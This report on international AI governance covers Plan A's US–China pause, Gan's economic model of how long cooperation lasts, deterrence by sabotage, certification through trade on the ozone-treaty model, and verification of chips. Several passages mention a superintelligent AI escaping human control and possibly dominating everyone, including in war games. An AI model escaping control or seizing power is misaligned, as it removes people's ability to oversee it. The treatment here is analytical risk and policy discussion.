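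Such a pause may not hold for five years. In an economic model published in November, two rivals are no longer willing to pay for enough monitoring after about nineteen months. That figure depends on invented payoffs, but the mechanism is plausible. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so each side has less and less time to respond if the other cheats.

### What each government would have to do

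*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, presents the plan as a year-by-year story and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments did nothing. They agree to ban an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve ever faster. Companies keep training better models, up to a limit on capabilities that the two governments raise together. The governments stop raising it when AI matches the top human experts in every field. Companies can then run more copies of existing models, and many of those copies work on making superintelligence safe. If that work failed, the pause could continue past 2040.

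Each government would declare its AI chips and let the other's inspectors count them. Inspectors in chip factories would make sure new chips went only to licensed data centres, and companies could train models only where the other side could audit them. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments could probably locate 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and manufacturers have records of their customers. Engineers would need another year or two to finish the monitoring equipment.

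Companies would also have to publish their research. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that training data centres would release logs of their activity, including each model's design and training method, but keep customers' conversations private. Rival companies and foreign governments could then spot a dangerous experiment almost immediately, whereas a company could hide one from inspectors who visited monthly.

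MIRI would do nearly the opposite and restrict research on better algorithms. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, one reader objected that open research would probably lead someone to a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. Others replied that Plan A also tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy is also dangerous. If only American and Chinese officials knew of such a method, either government could use it without the other finding out. Publishing research would make cheating at declared sites easier to detect, but it would also give better methods to anyone running a hidden site.

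Each government would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator. Other countries with AI programmes or important chip suppliers would join within a year or two, in return for access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

### Why the authors reject a longer halt

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the authors think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. Alexander argues that a fifty-year halt would probably collapse before it achieved anything. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and even the START treaties eventually lapsed. Like MIRI, Alexander expects dangerous training to fit eventually on clusters too small for inspectors to find.

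Inspectors might miss 1.5% of chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that a government using those chips in secret would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The declared projects would stay ahead of the secret one under Plan A because they would keep advancing slowly, but it would eventually overtake everyone if they halted completely.

That estimate matters a great deal, and nobody can test it in advance. It assumes that progress depends mainly on computing power. Kokotajlo argues that anyone who expects a small hidden project to succeed in two years should expect the leading companies, with far more chips, to succeed within months, which would make the present race even more frightening. This is a good argument for slowing down, but it gives no reason to think the hidden project would take longer.

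Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%.

### Destroying the new data centres

Chips would keep accumulating under Plan A, so its collapse could leave the world worse off than if nobody had signed. Kokotajlo gives the example of a country that is one year from superintelligence in 2029. By 2033, it might have enough extra computing power to get there in a month.

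Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the other's new data centres. Kokotajlo suggests combining two ways of doing this. Engineers could design new chips to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centres in a country like Mongolia, and China could build its own in a country like Canada, so that each could seize the other's data centres without attacking its homeland.

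Leaders might not be willing to use this power. If Washington destroyed China's data centres, Beijing would probably destroy America's, and by then both economies would depend on AI. The researcher Tom Davidson points out that a government might cheat because it expected its rival to avoid such a loss. Kokotajlo replies that the loss should be large, so that nobody destroys data centres over a tariff. He accepts that the threat might fail in an ambiguous case. For example, a new president might announce a safety breakthrough and restart development, and other governments might decide the risk was too small to justify wrecking their economies.

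Davidson would instead ban new data centres and let algorithms improve. If that deal collapsed, the countries would first have to build more chips, so the new race would start more slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative but warns that algorithmic advances can't be undone.

### How quickly a rival could catch up

The economist Li Gan has modelled how long a country would have to respond if its rival secretly resumed development during a pause. The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower's own research adds a certain amount of capability each month. The follower also learns from the leader's past work, a process called diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. If the leader stands still and these rates stay constant, the follower catches up after T months:

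T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

Here G is the gap, a is the monthly contribution of the follower's own research, δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the gap is 100 points, a is 3.4 and δ is 0.133. At first the follower gains 3.4 + 13.3 = 16.7 points a month, and at that rate it would close the gap in six months. But the follower has less to learn as it gets closer. When the gap is 50 points, it gains only about 10 a month, and near the end it gains little more than 3.4. The formula gives a catch-up time of about 12 months, so a leader that stops has roughly twice as long as its six-month lead suggests.

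Both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed doubles whenever computing power quadruples. The follower could therefore do its own research twice as fast after a year and four times as fast after two. While both sides comply, the gap stays the same, but a follower that started cheating later would close it sooner. In Gan's full model, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. The leader has that long to respond, if it can restart as soon as it discovers the cheating.

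### What the two sides would pay for monitoring

Gan adds the response window to a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one country breaks out and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6.

In these payoffs, Gan sets the value of surviving at 1 and the value of controlling the future at 4, which the two countries normally share equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2, so a joint pause is worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each.

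If the rival discovers a breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheating state gets only 1.0. When the chance of discovery is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which equals the 2.5 from complying when p is about 32%. Inspectors can therefore make cheating unattractive even if they miss most of it. But with a 32% chance of discovery, a government that cheated anyway would still have a 68% chance of success, which many leaders would find unacceptable.

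The shorter the window, the faster inspectors must be able to discover a breakout to reach 32%. If they would discover a breakout at an average rate of m per month, their chance of discovering it within w months is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. For this to reach 32%, m must be at least 0.383/w.

Each country must also prefer a monitored pause to a race. In Gan's model, monitoring at rate m reduces each side's payoff by 27 × m. Before that reduction, a joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither side will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Cooperation is possible only if 0.383/w is no more than 0.0556, which requires a window w of at least 6.89 months.

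| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Gain from the pause, per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| **12** | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.50 |
| **18** | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.50 |
| **24** | 5.74 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay them. Even before then, cooperation is possible but not certain, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

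### Five years against nineteen months

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. The answer varies a great deal when Gan changes the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| **None** | 18.9 |
| **Both countries do the same safety research, with checks** | 25.5 |
| **Monitoring costs half as much** | 31.8 |
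| **Monitoring costs twice as much** | Never |
| **The leader needs two months to restart** | 10.9 |
| **Computing power doubles every three months** | 10.9 |
| **The follower has as much computing power as the leader** | Never |
| **The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive** | 12.4 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides. Gan assumes it would reduce the risk of catastrophe under a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%. The figure for cheaper monitoring partly reflects the example's three-year pause. By month 31.8, a side that started cheating would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. For a five-year pause, the same equations give a limit of about 37 months, almost two years short of the full term.

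These dates depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan assumed figures for the growth of computing power, the cost of monitoring and the payoffs, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The model also assumes that the follower always takes 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. Its cost of monitoring covers only the resources used, and leaves out the harm that inspections can do to a state's security, which Coe and Vaynman emphasise.

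It also matters that Gan counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the paused leader. In the main example, even if the follower cheated from the first day and nobody responded for three years, the leader would still reach the final level of capability first after restarting. A breakout would then be worth much less, unless the follower could use its temporary lead to attack or coerce the leader.

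The model also differs from Plan A in ways that could change how long a pause lasts. In the model, the pause starts at an earlier stage, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering but does not yet match the best scientists. At Plan A's later stage, research in Gan's model would go ten times as fast with the same chips, so a given gap in capability would close sooner. Plan A also encourages other countries to catch up before the pause. That would spread power more widely but leave the United States and China closer to equal, which would shorten the window.

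Other features of Plan A would help the pause last longer. Its governments would limit economic growth to about one doubling a year by capping computing power and robots, so the number of chips would probably grow more slowly than Gan assumes. They would also have six years to make monitoring cheaper before the pause began. Most importantly, Plan A would try to confine cheats to the 1.5% of chips that inspectors had missed, whereas Gan's follower secretly resumes its normal programme. In the simple formula above, leaving the follower with only 1.5% of its chips would reduce its own research from 3.4 points a month to about 0.4 and lengthen the catch-up time from 12 months to about 26.

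A five-year pause is therefore possible, but only if inspectors can keep nearly all chips in declared data centres and quickly notice any misuse there. A shorter, renewable pause would probably be safer, with a limit on new chips and faster inspections each year.

### When the danger is too great to respond

Gan's payoffs assume that a race is dangerous but survivable. The AI Futures Project's own estimates are much worse, implying an 80% chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. A 36-month joint pause reduces this to 2.3%. These estimates should make a pause more attractive, but they also make it harder to enforce. If a rival broke out of the pause early on, the leader would rather stay paused than restart such a deadly race. The rival would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it.

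In this version of the model, safety research makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation is then possible only until month 10.4. Fear of catastrophe makes leaders want an agreement, as the first simple game showed, but it can also make them unwilling to punish anyone who breaks it. Plan A's threat to destroy data centres could solve this problem, because it would stop the cheat without restarting the race.

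The benefits of a pause also depend on what happens after one country completes development. The low figure of 2.3% assumes that the first country to finish somehow removes the danger from the other country's AI. If the other country instead continues until it finishes too, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79%, compared with 7% under the more favourable assumption. An agreement that doesn't cover what both countries do after the pause might achieve very little.

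### Starting with American companies

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should probably have regulated its own companies first in the story, and then asked China to match it. Frontier companies use perhaps half their computing power for research and training. Kokotajlo suggests limiting this to 20%, with the rest going to serving customers. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers copy so much from American ones. Gan's main example gives this some support, since diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. But that share follows from the lag and catch-up time the example assumes.

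If China keeps racing, the type of rule the US follows matters. In Gan's model, limiting the monthly risk that American AI may create raises the global chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the limit slows the US most at the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets China catch up. Requiring the US to use 5% of its computing power for capability research and 25% for safety research instead lowers the chance to 41%. A fixed computing budget like Kokotajlo's 20% rule therefore seems more promising than a risk limit, although Gan did not test that rule.

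There is also some support inside the industry. In the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways of pacing AI.

### Earlier models of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), the philosophers Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman studied why rivals give up safety to win. In their model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The safety level is also the team's chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

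Suppose the leader's skill is 0.3 higher than its rival's, and each knows the other's skill. If the rival thinks losing is as bad as disaster, it will accept almost any risk to win. To stay ahead, the leader must then lower its safety level to 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster. If the rival thinks losing is only half as bad as disaster, the leader can choose 0.6. A narrow lead and strong hostility both make a race more dangerous, and both would make an agreement harder to reach.

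The three authors found that teams may take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager reached a more mixed conclusion in 2024. A leader that learns its rival is far behind can be more careful, but rivals that learn they are close may both hurry. Publishing research without limiting development could therefore speed up a race. Plan A would combine publication with limits on development, so openness would be much more likely to help.

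These models explain why countries race but not how long a pause could last. Gan's main addition is to connect the rivals' incentives to the length of a pause.

*The Manhattan Trap* argues more broadly that racing defeats its own purpose. A country that races for security risks losing control of its AI, gives its rivals a reason to attack, and may weaken its own democracy. Kokotajlo adds that a president or chief executive who controlled superintelligence might become a dictator. People who want the United States to beat China because the United States is a democracy therefore have reason to worry that winning could make it less democratic.

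### Why an agreement must come before the finish

If the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted for the United States became decisive, Washington would have little reason to accept limits on itself, and China could not enforce them. Rendall and colleagues warn that an AI that escaped control might itself come to dominate everyone.

The winner of an AI race might still sign a treaty. The United States offered to limit itself in 1921, when it was best placed to win the naval race, and in 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs. But it did not expect either advantage to last without great expense or effort. An AI lead might also be temporary. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who expect espionage to erode it, and the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, a winner would still face nuclear-armed rivals and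 have good reasons to bargain.

An agreement after victory is therefore most likely if the victory is incomplete. If one country could disarm the others, any treaty would be closer to a surrender. If humans lose control of the AI, it will be too late for any agreement. Kokotajlo thinks that losing control is more likely than not in a race, but even someone who puts the chance at 10% has a strong reason to negotiate earlier.

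Fear might change leaders' minds quickly, but too late to do much good. The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games in which participants play governments and companies. In many of them, the United States and China agree to shut down their data centres, but usually only after a superintelligent AI has escaped control. The games are weak evidence about how real presidents would behave, since the organisers' assumptions shape them.

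The period just before the race ends would also be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* imagines China learning that the United States will reach superintelligence three months before China does. China might accept defeat, attack American data centres or seek a deal. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government could be quick to strike if it feared losing its nuclear deterrent, even if that fear were unjustified.

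The best time for a deal is when both sides understand the danger and neither is sure of winning, and that period could be short. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders currently expect their position to improve with time and do not take loss of control very seriously. They may want a deal once they decide they cannot catch up, but by then the Americans may be too confident to offer one.

China might also be unable to prove that it was complying. Smugglers have brought in chips that even the Chinese government may be unable to locate, and the United States would probably not believe that it couldn't find them. Kokotajlo therefore thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them. China could make its compliance easier to prove by starting a complete list of its chips now, since it will need one for almost any agreement.

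### Deterrence without a treaty

In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative that requires no treaty. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the world, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating if necessary to missile strikes on data centres. They argued that sabotage is easy enough that this threat already exists.

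This has an advantage over a treaty because the US Senate does not have to approve it and China does not have to admit inspectors. It might also make governments hesitate before starting a secret project. But it is less stable than nuclear deterrence. A country can wait to retaliate until nuclear missiles are on their way, but to stop a rival from building superintelligence, it would have to attack before the rival succeeded. It may have only intelligence reports about what some chips were doing. Attacking too early could start a war over an ordinary commercial model, and attacking too late might be useless.

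Governments would therefore still need to know what was happening in one another's data centres, but would lack the inspections that a treaty could provide. They would also have less time to decide as computing power grew. A state could make sabotage harder by hiding its chips, spreading them out or improving its defences. Gan notes that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum earlier warned that technological advances can make deterrence temporary.

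The threat would also be too extreme for many disputes. Kokotajlo gives the example of a Chinese company developing AI that learns continuously on the job, which might make existing safety methods fail. American officials might consider this reckless while Chinese regulators considered it safe. The US probably wouldn't bomb a data centre over it, so the two governments would have to negotiate anyway.

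Sabotage is more useful for enforcing an agreement than for replacing one. The treaty would define what each side must not do, and inspectors would reduce the chance of a mistaken attack. Each side's ability to disable the other's data centres would give both a reason to comply, much as the ability to build more missiles did under the nuclear treaties. If no agreement is possible, the United States and China could still tell each other which projects they would treat as a bid for dominance, and use their new incident channel to explain activity that could be mistaken for such a bid.

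## Shared standards enforced through trade: the certification proposal and the ozone treaty

States can also enforce a treaty through trade. Under one proposal, they would adopt common safety rules for AI developers, an international body would certify each country's regulator, and certified countries would refuse to trade AI products and chips with uncertified ones. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used similar trade bans to protect the ozone layer, and every country eventually joined it. This approach could probably raise safety standards among companies, but it would do little to stop a government racing in secret.

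### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization modelled on the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. The scheme has five steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards and write them into their own laws.
2. Each government's regulator licenses and monitors the companies in its territory.
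3. The organisation audits each government, checking both its laws and its ability to enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse to import AI products, or goods made with AI, from uncertified countries. They also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.
5. Countries that do not impose these trade bans lose their own certificates.

Governments often fail to punish a violator because each hopes another will bear the cost. The optional fifth step addresses this by putting a government's own access to the market at risk if it keeps trading with a violator. Trager and colleagues admit that the rule would also make the scheme more fragile, since the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

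The certification proposal suggests, as an example, requiring a licence to train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP or to run a data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training above the same amount. Under the certification proposal, a company could still train such a model if it satisfied its regulator, so the scheme would slow a race only as much as the agreed standards did.

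The organisation would audit national regulators rather than companies, partly to protect secrets. International inspectors who examined OpenAI or DeepSeek might take valuable methods back to their own countries, so American officials would inspect American companies and Chinese officials would inspect Chinese ones. That reduces the danger Coe and Vaynman describe, but each country would have to trust the other's officials. A regulator that wanted its own companies to win could approve a dangerous project and still keep records that satisfied the auditors.

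World Trade Organization (WTO) rules would probably allow the trade bans. According to Trager and colleagues, governments may restrict trade to protect life, health or essential security, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. A common international standard would make it easier to prove that a ban is not arbitrary.

### What has happened since 2023

Trager and colleagues hoped governments would start the process at a global summit and settle the organisation's structure within six months. The Bletchley summit that November produced a declaration instead. Trager and colleagues also assumed that leading countries would soon license AI developers at home. The United States has moved in that direction, but mostly through informal pressure on companies.

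The idea is still part of the debate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, assesses whether countries do some of what certification would require, such as cooperating on investigations and taking action against foreign AI companies.

Agreeing on standards may have become harder because countries have been writing their own rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that some countries ban certain AI practices outright, while others permit them under conditions. An agreement written for one approach would be hard to fit into the laws of a country that used the other. Only a handful of the twenty have bans based on what a model can do, which is the kind of rule a treaty on frontier AI might need.

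### How the ozone treaty worked

By the 1980s scientists had strong evidence that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, were damaging the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol at first required industrialised countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

The ozone treaty's trade rules are in *Article 4*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. Parties had to stop importing the main CFCs from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting those CFCs to them in 1993. They also had to list products that contained the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-parties. A non-party could be exempted from the bans if it obeyed the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it.

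Developing countries that used little of the chemicals received ten extra years to comply, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them. In November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat.

The parties can also tighten the limit on any chemical the treaty already covers, and the new limit binds all of them without another round of ratification. Expert panels, which include people from the affected industries, tell them which substitutes are ready. In 1990 the parties turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. Only adding new chemicals requires a formal amendment, which each country must ratify.

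The treaty now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations, and they have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. A 2022 scientific assessment published by NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The Antarctic ozone hole in 2026 was the largest in a decade, but NOAA (2026) attributed its size to the weather and still considers the long-term recovery on track.

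### Why countries joined and complied

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty. The parties must therefore design it so that each country does better by joining and complying than by staying out or cheating. His models suggested that treaties attract many members mainly when cooperation gains them little over acting alone.

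Trade bans can change this. Suppose that obeying a treaty costs a country 4 and that its own efforts bring it a benefit of 1. It benefits from other countries' efforts whether or not it joins, so staying out saves it 3. Suppose also that losing all its foreign trade in the affected goods would cost it 10. If the treaty's members make up 20% of the world market, staying out costs the country only 2 in lost trade, so it will not join, but at 40% it would lose 4, so it will. The threshold is 30%, where the lost trade equals the 3 it saves by staying out. Beyond that, each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest.

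The best threats never have to be carried out. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives the example of the steel tariffs that the United States imposed in 2002. The WTO ruled against them, and the European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on products such as Florida citrus fruit, less than a year before a presidential election in which Florida would matter. George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

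The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty adopted in 1997, had no such threat. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a penalty of 30%. It could avoid this by refusing to accept a target for the next period, or by demanding a very generous one. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below the 1990 level, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30% above that target, and it later left the treaty.

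Barrett credits the ozone treaty's success to its starting conditions as well as to trade bans. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), he calls those conditions "unusually favorable". Ozone loss harmed every country, replacing the chemicals responsible was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were also best placed to sell the substitutes.

### Aviation as a precedent for auditing regulators

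The Montreal Protocol shows how trade can enforce a treaty, but civil aviation is a closer precedent for certifying governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how well each country oversees its airlines, airports and aircraft. ICAO cannot ground planes, but other governments enforce its standards, as when the US Federal Aviation Administration bars a country's airlines because their regulator does not meet them. China recognises foreign flight crews' licences only if the licensing requirements meet ICAO's minimum standards.

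ICAO also helps countries that fail its audits. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States provided training there. Such help makes a bad audit less humiliating and gives a weak regulator a realistic way to improve.

Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while the number of passengers grew many thousandfold. Factors other than ICAO's oversight probably explain most of that improvement, since aircraft improved enormously and ICAO began its current audit programme only in 1999. Their figures on money laundering are more relevant, showing that the share of countries complying with the international standards rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Outside assessments can evidently lead governments to change their laws, though it is much harder to tell whether criminals launder less money.

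Airlines also have better reasons to cooperate than AI developers do. A crash is bad for business, and an airline gains little by being first with a dangerous new design. A regulator can also refuse a plane permission to land, but people can use a foreign AI model over the internet. If the model's weights are public, they can download a copy, and a later trade ban won't remove it.

### Chips as leverage, and whom they would move

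Chips would give an AI treaty stronger leverage over most countries than CFCs gave the ozone treaty, because many countries could make CFCs but very few can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Most uncertified countries would struggle to train a frontier model if the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all refused to supply them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a related proposal by the researcher Haydn Belfield for a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

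Trade restrictions give the least leverage over the two countries that matter most, China and the United States. American export controls already keep the best chips from China, so China would lose less by remaining uncertified. The United States designs most of the chips and has the strongest models, so other countries would hurt themselves by cutting it off. Barrett noticed a similar problem with the Kyoto Protocol, which threatened to bar violators from selling emission permits. The countries that bought those permits did not want their suppliers punished. A business in Germany or India that relied on American AI would not want a ban on it either.

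A ban on goods made with uncertified AI would be especially hard to enforce. The ozone treaty's parties considered a similar ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. They concluded in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17* that such a ban was "not feasible", and the treaty succeeded without it. It would be at least as hard for a customs officer to tell whether an engineer had used an uncertified model to design a car. An AI treaty should probably restrict chips and direct access to models, and leave other goods alone.

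Cheating on the ozone treaty also leaves evidence in the air. When emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, rose unexpectedly in the 2010s, scientists used atmospheric measurements to trace at least half of them to one region, without needing permission to inspect a factory. An illegal training run leaves no evidence in the air, so an AI treaty could not rely on this kind of check.

Even with this advantage, the ozone treaty has gaps. The parties still cannot explain why measured emissions of another chemical, HFC-23, differ from what countries report. In November 2026 they failed to agree on new measures against illegal trade. The treaty also exempts chemicals used as ingredients for other products. Reimann et al. (2026) estimate that emissions of these chemicals could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. An exemption that looks harmless at first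 can become a serious problem if the exempted activity grows, which is a good reason to be wary of exempting research or military work from an AI treaty.

The largest difference is how much a country could gain by staying out. No country expected to dominate the world by making more CFCs, and replacements did much the same job. Superintelligence has no comparable substitute, and a government that expects it to be militarily decisive may accept a large loss of trade to get it. In the example above, if the savings from staying out rose from 3 to 12, even a trade ban by every other country would not be enough to make a country join.

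### What poorer states and middle powers would want

Most countries are not racing to build frontier AI, so a treaty could require little of them at first. They would still have to pass laws, train officials and perhaps give up cheap AI services from uncertified suppliers. Like the states without nuclear weapons in 1968, they would expect something in return.

Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could monitor companies directly for any government that requested it. A small country would not need its own team of AI experts, though it would still have to impose the penalties. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) proposes another way to share the cost, in which governments would license private regulators to oversee AI companies. Poorer countries could use regulators that had already invested in meeting richer countries' standards.

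Helping poorer countries regulate AI would also make it easier for them to get advanced AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) notes that future rules might limit access to powerful models in countries with inadequate oversight. Poorer countries would reasonably see this as a threat unless the same agreement paid for the oversight. The ozone fund's budget of about $230 million a year suggests paying for oversight could be cheap. Giving every country its own computing power would cost far more, so shared access to models is a more realistic offer.

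Copying the ozone treaty's later deadlines for poor countries would need more care. A poor country could take ten years to build a full regulator without much danger, because few companies there would be training large models. But if it were also exempt from the training limits for ten years, foreign companies might build their data centres there, so limits on the largest training runs would have to apply everywhere from the start.

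Middle powers would want a say in the rules, and some have the leverage to demand one. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan are essential to the chip supply, and the European Union is a market that few AI companies would want to lose. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. That might attract the United States and China, but other members would need enough votes to stop those two from writing the standards for their own benefit.

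Middle powers may care even more about reliable access than about votes. In June, Washington cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5. A country that gave up its own frontier programme would want a guarantee that this could not happen to it while it kept its certificate. Washington would find that guarantee hard to give, because it would limit US freedom to control exports for security reasons.

### A looser system of pledges and reviews

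Under the Paris climate agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target, reports on its progress and is expected to make a stronger pledge every five years. No country faces a penalty for missing its target. In Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, the former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes adapting this model to AI. Governments would regularly strengthen their commitments and agree on common definitions, incident reporting and independent testing of dangerous models.

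Such a system would be much easier to start, because China and the United States could make different pledges and neither would have to accept a foreign body's verdict on its regulator. Countries would also gain experience with the shared definitions and tests that a certification scheme would need.

Voluntary climate pledges have a discouraging record, though. After a 1988 conference in Toronto, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to cut emissions 20% by 2005, and Barrett reports that none did. He later told Inside Climate News that the Paris agreement fails to assure countries that others will do their part. In an AI race, each side needs that assurance above all else before it slows down.

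Palacio recognises the problem and wants political bodies that can impose consequences on governments that ignore their commitments. Those bodies would make her proposal considerably stricter than the Paris agreement, and the great powers would object to it for many of the same reasons they would object to certification.

| Risk | Certification and trade bans | Pledges and reviews |
|---|---|---|
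| **A careless company** | It needs a licence from its regulator | Depends on what its government pledged |
| **A company that moves to a country with weak rules** | It loses customers and access to chips | Other governments can criticise the host |
| **A government that stops enforcing the rules** | It may lose its certificate and trade | It faces criticism at the next review |
| **A dangerous model that people have already downloaded** | Little effect | Little effect |
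| **A secret or military project** | Outside the scheme | Covered only if the government discloses it |

The last row describes the most serious weakness. Trager and colleagues exclude AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. They argue that private companies lead the field, that military agreements take longer, and that civilian rules would provide useful practice. American companies invested about $47 billion in AI in 2022, compared with about $3 billion from the US government, so it was sensible to start with civilian AI.

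But the certification proposal leaves the same gap as the defence exemption in the Council of Europe's convention. A government could declare its leading company's project a defence programme and keep the same researchers and chips. Governments would have more reason to do this as models became more useful to armies. To close the gap, certification would have to cover every large cluster of chips, whoever owned it, and governments would have to give outsiders some way to check their military data centres.

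## Checking compliance: what inspectors could establish about chips and training

Suppose a country declares a data centre with 10,000 advanced AI chips, says the centre mostly serves customers, and promises not to train any model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the chips run at 40% of capacity, the centre performs about 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and could reach the limit in 29 days. With only a tenth of the chips, it would need about nine and a half months. Inspectors who came once a year could therefore arrive long after a violation.

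Inspectors would have to establish that the country has no large hidden stock of chips, and that its declared chips are not doing forbidden work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a cheat will choose whichever check is easier to evade, so even excellent monitoring at the declared site would achieve little if the country could hide a second one. At present, governments could probably find a large second site unless its owner took great care to conceal it. They could not yet be confident about what the declared chips were doing, because most of the technology for monitoring this has worked only in laboratory tests or simulations.

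### Are these all the chips?

Counting the chips at the declared site is fairly easy. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests giving each chip a unique identifier, and cites the tamper-evident seals that nuclear inspectors already use. Inspectors would only need to check a random sample. If the country had moved 500 of the 10,000 chips elsewhere and left dummies in their place, a random check of 60 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy.

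Finding chips at other sites is harder, and the best place to start is the factory. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the advanced packaging. Inspectors could register each new chip there and later check where a random sample had gone. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a treaty under which governments would report the location of every such chip and keep the chips only in approved facilities or, for a limited time, in transit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) also recommends tracking chips instead of relying on a search for secret data centres.

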